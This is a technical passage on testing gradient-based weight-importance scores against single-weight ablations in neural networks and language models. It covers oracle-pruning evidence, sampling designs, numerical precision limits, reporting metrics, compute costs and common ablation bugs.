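Even knowing the joint effect exactly might not identify the best weights to delete if the model will be retrained afterwards. Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested this by training about 37,000 models, mostly image networks. They define oracle pruning as choosing the set of weights whose removal raises the training loss least. They removed different sets of units, measured the loss immediately, retrained the models and measured their accuracy on new data. If the loss after pruning is a good guide, it should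 have a clear negative correlation with the final accuracy.

A very small network for handwritten digits made it possible to try every selection of units within a layer. With 20 percent of the first layer removed, the Kendall correlation was −0.60, so the loss was a useful guide. The correlation was −0.51 at 50 percent and +0.24, the wrong sign, at 80 percent. With half the units removed from all three convolutional layers, it was −0.14.

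For larger networks, Feng and colleagues tested random selections of units to remove, each containing half the units in most layers. The correlation between loss after pruning and performance after retraining was 0.02 for ResNet56, 0.01 for VGG19 and 0.19 for ResNet18. It would have been clearly negative if low loss were a useful guide. In VGG19, 71 percent of the random selections performed better after retraining than the one with the lowest loss after pruning. In ResNet56, only 25 percent did, so choosing the lowest loss still beat most random choices there.

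Feng and colleagues also compared a first-order Taylor score with final accuracy in ResNet50 and found a correlation of 0.046 (p = 0.39). They read the positive sign as contradicting the method and consider weight size, which had a correlation of −0.006, more consistent with expectations. Neither correlation differs reliably from zero, so the test shows no advantage for either score. Pruning ResNet50 in five rounds, with retraining after each, still left the loss after each round nearly unrelated to the final result.

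These results are weaker evidence against oracle pruning than the paper suggests, because a random selection of half the units is rarely a good one. The clearest example is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Before retraining, its ten pruned versions had losses between 6.98 and 7.07, whereas assigning equal probability to all 1,000 categories gives a loss of 6.91. Pruning had effectively destroyed all ten models, so the experiment did not compare a nearly intact model with a badly damaged one, and the small differences in loss could hardly predict how well each model would recover.

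The test closest to a language model used TinyLLaVA-3.1B, which answers questions about images. Feng and colleagues pruned its language component in four ways and retrained each version. In five of the six pairs, the version with the lower loss after pruning performed worse after retraining. But the final scores ranged only from 76.28 to 76.75, and four versions are too few to establish a pattern. In the earlier LLaMA-7B test by Ma and colleagues, retraining also reversed the small gap between the linear and squared scores.

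Feng and colleagues say that scores based on the Taylor expansion do outperform weight size when a model is pruned without retraining. Their objection therefore does not apply to experiments that delete weights and test the model immediately, as Orgad and colleagues did. Feng and colleagues also found that results after a fraction of the full retraining predict final performance much better than results before retraining. For engineers who plan to retrain, briefly retraining several pruned candidates may therefore be a better use of computation than refining the scores.

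## How to check the scores against ablation

No one has published error rates for the first-order estimate across ordinary single weights, so anyone who relies on the scores has to measure the error in their own model. Zeroing about 2,000 weights one at a time shows how often the estimates have the right sign, order and size. For a model with 8 billion weights, this takes less than a day on one GPU.

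### Which weights to test

A sample of weights to ablate needs both high-scoring weights and weights from other score levels. A purely random sample would contain almost none of the high-scoring weights that most claims concern. Testing only those weights could mislead, because their errors may be unlike the errors of other weights. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, ran into this problem with activation patching. They made 256 exact measurements per layer in Gemma-2-9B and used the errors to correct the estimates for the other neurons. When they measured only the neurons with the highest estimates and shifted the rest by the median error, the average error nearly doubled on two of three tasks. The average error fell by 17 to 26 percent when they chose 64 of the measurements by ranking the neurons by absolute estimate, dividing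 them into eight equal bands and drawing eight from each.

A similar design for weights could look like this:

| Group | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 25 from each of eight score bands, in each of seven matrix types | 1,400 | Typical accuracy |
| Highest absolute scores, half of them negative | 300 | The weights that claims usually concern |
| Largest weights | 150 | The longest steps to zero |
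| Largest products of weight and incoming activation | 150 | Possible super weights, which size alone fails to identify |

The seven types are the query, key, value and output matrices in attention layers and the gate, up and down matrices in feedforward layers. The last three groups are not representative, so they need separate results. Averages over the first group should count each type in proportion to its size, since a gate matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 14 times as many weights as a value matrix.

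Testing 1,000 randomly drawn low-scoring weights cannot rule out rare exceptions. Even if none of them has a large effect, up to 0.3 percent of low-scoring weights could still have one (at 95 percent confidence), which is 24 million weights out of 8 billion. Kramár and colleagues cover more components by patching random groups of low-scoring ones together. If none of 1,000 groups of 1,000 weights had a large effect, the limit would fall to about 24,000 weights, provided that effects within a group do not cancel. If a group did have a large effect, its weights would need to be tested individually, because the effect could come from interactions between them rather than from a single weight.

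### Running the ablations

1. Load the model in 32-bit precision, switch off dropout and other randomness, and keep the batch size, the order of the texts and the type of GPU fixed.
2. Choose the scoring texts and an equal number of held-out texts from the same source. Record the intact model's loss on every text, and compute the gradient of the average loss on the scoring texts.
3. For each sampled weight, save its value, set it to zero, record the loss on every text and copy the saved value back.
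4. After every 50 weights, run the intact model again. Every loss should match the original exactly.

The prediction and the measurement must use the same texts and the same loss. If the original scores came from 128 texts and the check uses 16, the gradient has to be computed again on those 16.

On the scoring texts, any disagreement between the estimates and the measurements comes from the Taylor approximation, numerical error or a bug. On the held-out texts, it can also come from sampling error. If the estimates match the measurements on the scoring texts but not on the held-out texts, the remedy is to compute the scores on more texts. If they match on neither, more texts won't help.

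The measured effect of an ablation also varies between sets of texts, which limits how well any estimate can predict it on held-out texts. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, removed each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and measured the effect on two sets of 100 examples. The rankings of heads by effect on the two sets had a Spearman correlation of 0.974. Single weights have much smaller effects, so their rankings will probably be less consistent.

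### Numerical precision and the smallest detectable change

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so rounding can erase very small changes in loss. The table shows the gap between neighboring numbers that a computer can store near 2.34, the loss of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's Python model.

| Format | Bits for the fraction | Gap near 2.34 |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 7 | 0.016 |
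| float16 | 10 | 0.002 |
| float32 | 23 | 0.00000024 |
| float64 | 52 | 0.0000000000000004 |

Deleting an important weight in that model changed the loss by 0.00042, a change too small to show up in either 16-bit format. Most software calculates the loss itself in 32 bits, but the activations used to calculate it may still have 16-bit errors. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) compared activations at the last token of the prompt when only the batch size changed. They typically differed by 0.5 to 1.3 percent in bfloat16, depending on the model, and by about an eighth as much in float16. In float32, nearly all activations in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B were identical. The software's deterministic mode was on throughout, but it makes repeated runs match only if the batch size stays the same.

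These errors also change the model's predictions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when the batch size changed in bfloat16, the probability of the most likely token varied with a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.005. At a probability of 0.5, a shift of 0.003 changes a token's loss by about 0.006. If the errors are independent, averaging over 32,768 tokens reduces this to about 0.00003, which is still as large as the whole effect of deleting the example weight in Pythia-70m.

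Some GPUs also speed up 32-bit matrix multiplication by rounding the inputs to 10 fraction bits, a shortcut called TF32. Zhang and colleagues turned it off for their main tests on attention heads.

Repeating a run can detect randomness but not rounding error. Zeroing a weight slightly changes the later activations, which then round differently, and a second run reproduces the same rounding. To measure this error, researchers can shrink 200 low-scoring weights by 0.1 percent, one at a time. The true effects should be close to zero, so nearly all of the measured changes are noise. Three times the standard deviation of these changes is a reasonable threshold for detecting a real effect.

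The average of these 200 changes can also help detect a rounding error in the baseline loss. Every measured effect subtracts this same loss, so an error in it shifts all effects in the same direction and could give thousands of tiny effects the wrong sign. Such an error may also have contributed to the improvement that Zhang and colleagues got from shifting all their estimates together. When they recalculated the model's final step in 64 bits, the improvement fell from 17–26 percent to 10–23 percent.

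### What to report

Sign agreement is the share of weights whose deletion changes the loss in the predicted direction. It should leave out effects below the detection limit and report how many were left out. It should also be compared with guessing, because if 85 percent of deletions raise the loss, always predicting a rise is right 85 percent of the time. Agreement far below half usually means that the code reverses the sign somewhere. Sign conventions differ between papers, and the score of Datta and colleagues is the negative of the signed score of Orgad and colleagues.

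An overall rank correlation depends mostly on ordinary weights, so it can be high even when there are errors among the top-ranked weights. The following numbers are invented and are in units of 0.000001.

| Weight | Predicted change in loss | Measured change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 110 |
| B | 300 | 150 |
| C | 250 | 320 |
| D | 200 | 900 |
| E | 90 | 80 |
| F | 70 | 75 |
| G | 50 | 45 |
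| H | 30 | 32 |
| I | 20 | 18 |
| J | 10 | 11 |
| K | 5 | 4 |
| L | 2 | 3 |

The scores rank the top four weights in the reverse order of their measured effects, a correlation of −1. This happens even though every predicted sign is correct, the overall Spearman correlation is 0.93, and the median ratio of measured to predicted change is 0.98. Choosing the two weights with the highest scores would select A and B, whose measured effects total 260, and miss C and D, whose effects total 1,220.

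Real comparisons have shown a milder form of this problem. Zhang and Wang describe attribution patching's overall ranking of attention heads as strong, with Kendall correlations of up to 0.72. But on a task where GPT-2 has to supply a year later than a given one, the estimated and true top five heads overlapped by only 70.1 percent.

The overall correlation can also understate how well the scores predict ablation effects. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found lower correlations between gradient-based scores and ablation effects when it included every token, and suggests that the main reason was noise among the many low-scoring tokens. It is therefore best to report rank correlations for the whole representative sample, for each score band and for the top group.

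Large effects influence Pearson's correlation more than small ones do. In the invented table it is only 0.42, which would reveal the problem, but in other data it can be higher than the rank correlation. *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of an image-generating model, reports a median Pearson correlation of 0.76 and a Spearman correlation of 0.56 for the features that process text. The predictions were accurate for strong influences, while noise determined the order of weaker ones. A single extreme value can also raise Pearson's correlation above the rank correlation. In one test of 64 components, *reward-lens* (2026) found a Pearson correlation of 0.42 and a Spearman correlation of 0.125, which was not statistically significant.

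To check whether predicted effects are the right size, researchers can divide each measured change by its prediction and report the median and spread of these ratios. They should leave out predictions close to zero because these produce enormous ratios. A fitted line is harder to interpret. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found a slope of 0.531 between estimated and measured effects, with an R² of 0.27, and concluded that the estimates were about twice too large. For an ordinary least-squares line, however, those two numbers imply that the estimates and measurements had almost the same spread, so the low slope mostly reflects the weak correlation.

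Finally, the overlap of the top sets shows whether a list contains the right weights. A sample can show what share of the listed weights have large effects, but it gives only a rough estimate of how many important weights the list misses. Each of the 1,400 weights in the representative group stands for 5.7 million others on average. If even one low-scoring weight in that group has a large effect, the model may contain far more such weights than a list of 80,000 could hold. Average error can't replace overlap as a measure, because it can improve while overlap gets worse. In one setting, Zhang and colleagues lowered the average error by 11 percent, but the share of the true top ten they found fell from 99.2 to 97.0 percent.

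### Shrinking a weight in steps

Shrinking a weight by 1, 10, 50 and 100 percent shows where the estimate stops being accurate. If s is the fraction removed, the predicted change in loss is −s w_i g_i. With constant curvature, the ratio of measured to predicted change is

1 − s h_i w_i / (2g_i)

This ratio starts near 1 and moves away from it in proportion to s. A sharp bend in the curve is a sign of higher-order terms, as under saturation. The table shows the ratio for three examples from the discussion of single-weight errors. The last example uses the change in the first token's share of attention instead of the change in loss.

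| Shrinkage | Weight of 0.02 | Weight of 2 | Saturated attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 0.99 | −4.00 | 13.2 |
| 100% | 0.98 | −9.00 | 186 |

For the weight of 2, the error is already visible at the 10 percent step. Under saturation, the estimate looks acceptable at 1 percent but is badly wrong at 50 percent, so an estimate that is accurate for a small step may still be wrong for deletion.

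The 1 percent step also tests the code. Raising the weight by 1 percent as well, and taking half the difference between the two losses, cancels the curvature term. If the result still differs clearly from the prediction, the likely cause is a bug or too little numerical precision.

This test works only for weights with fairly high scores. Shrinking a weight with a score of 0.00001 by 1 percent should change the loss by 0.0000001, which is less than the gap between adjacent 32-bit numbers near 2.34. For a similar reason, Zhao and colleagues ignored effects below 0.00001 when they shrank hidden-state vectors in 32-bit precision. In bfloat16, rounding could also turn a 1 percent reduction into anything from about 0.7 to 1.3 percent.

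### What the check costs

Suppose a model with 8 billion weights runs on 16 scoring texts and 16 held-out texts of 2,048 tokens each, or 65,536 tokens in total. One forward pass over all the texts takes about 1.05 × 10¹⁵ operations. In 32-bit precision without TF32, a data-center GPU might sustain 4 × 10¹³ operations per second, a tenth of the earlier 16-bit figure, so each pass takes about 26 seconds.

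| Part of the check | Forward passes | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing 2,000 weights | 2,000 | 14.6 |
| Measuring noise with 200 tiny changes | 200 | 1.5 |
| Four extra steps for 100 high-scoring weights | 400 | 2.9 |
| Rerunning the intact model | 40 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2,640 | 19.2 |

With 128 texts in each set, the check would take about six days, but it is easy to divide among several GPUs. The 32-bit weights take up 32 gigabytes and the gradients another 32, but the gradients are needed only once.

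Measurements take far less time with short prompts. Zhang and colleagues used a single short prompt for each measurement in Gemma-2-9B, so they needed only 1.3 to 2.1 seconds per layer for a first-order estimate and 256 exact measurements of neurons.

### Errors in the ablation itself

A faulty ablation can make good estimates look bad. Huang found an example in existing code meant to remove one attention head at a time from GPT-2 small. Each attention layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side, and a projection matrix then mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's contribution. The correct method zeroes the slice before the projection.

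On a task of repeating a word from earlier in the text, the effects measured by the two methods had a Pearson correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again did not overlap.

The faulty code changed the model's output, so a change in output doesn't prove that an ablation is correct. Huang instead wrote automated tests to confirm that the corrected method zeroes only the intended slice and that switching the ablation off restores the original output exactly.

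The deletion of a single weight W_ab can be checked by confirming that output a changes by −W_ab x_b at every token and the matrix's other outputs stay the same. The ablation can also be done by leaving the weight alone and subtracting W_ab x_b from output a at every token, and the two methods should agree to within the detection limit. If every measured effect is exactly zero, the software may be using a separate copy of the weights, for instance because it has merged the query, key and value matrices to save time.

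The choice of metric can also hide real effects. GPT-2 small got none of Huang's arithmetic problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. On the word-repetition task its accuracy was 99.5 percent, and ablating a head could make the correct word much less likely while still leaving it the most likely word. Measuring the log-probability of the correct answer can detect effects in both cases.

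Accuracy is far too coarse to measure the effect of deleting most single weights, especially on multiple-choice tests. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, OLMo-7B still answered most science questions correctly after deletions that raised its perplexity more than 4,000-fold. The model only had to rank four given answers, which it could still do fairly often even when it predicted text very poorly.

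### Is zero the right reference value?

Zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement value for an activation. The activation may never be close to zero in normal use, so zeroing it can disrupt later layers in ways that have little to do with the information it carries. Mean ablation, a common alternative, replaces the activation with its average over a set of texts.

Zero and mean ablation often give similar results. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, removed sets of components from five models and compared the drops in accuracy under each method. The drops correlated at 0.90 to 0.97 for attention heads and feedforward blocks, and at 0.80 to 0.98 for neurons.

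Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, made the same comparison for the 1 percent of units that respond most strongly to a grammatical pattern. The correlation was at least 0.988 in five of seven models, but 0.766 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.541 in GPT2-XL. In those five models, the average activation was almost zero, so the two interventions were nearly identical. GPT2-XL is a more informative test because its averages were often clearly different from zero.

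A weight has no average over texts, because it is the same for every text. Zero also has a clear meaning for a weight in a matrix, since it removes the connection between one input and one output. But if the input x_b is usually close to 3, deleting the connection mainly shifts the output by a constant −3W_ab. To remove only the part that varies, researchers can zero the weight and add W_ab x̄_b to the output, where x̄_b is the average input. The first-order estimate for this version is

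−W_ab (g_ab − x̄_b g_a)

Here g_ab is the weight's gradient, and g_a is the gradient with respect to a constant added to output a at every token. If this estimate is much smaller than the usual one, the weight matters mainly because it adds a constant to output a.

The best reference value depends on the question. Zero is right for pruning, because pruning sets weights to zero. Returning each weight to its value before fine-tuning, w₀, makes more sense for finding out which changes during fine-tuning matter, and gives the estimate −(w_i − w₀)g_i. For the scaling weights in most normalization layers, the neutral value is 1, and setting one of these weights to zero switches off a whole channel.

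Even in a matrix, the effect of zeroing one weight depends on how the model stores its computation. Suppose an attention head passes on a signal through two value weights, v₁ and v₂, and two output weights, o₁ and o₂, with strength v₁o₁ + v₂o₂. If v₁ and o₁ are 1 and the others are 0, the strength is 1. If all four are 0.707, the strength is also 1 and the head does the same thing. Deleting v₁ removes the whole signal in the first case and half of it in the second. Comparing the scores with ablation can't detect this dependence, because both use the weights as stored.
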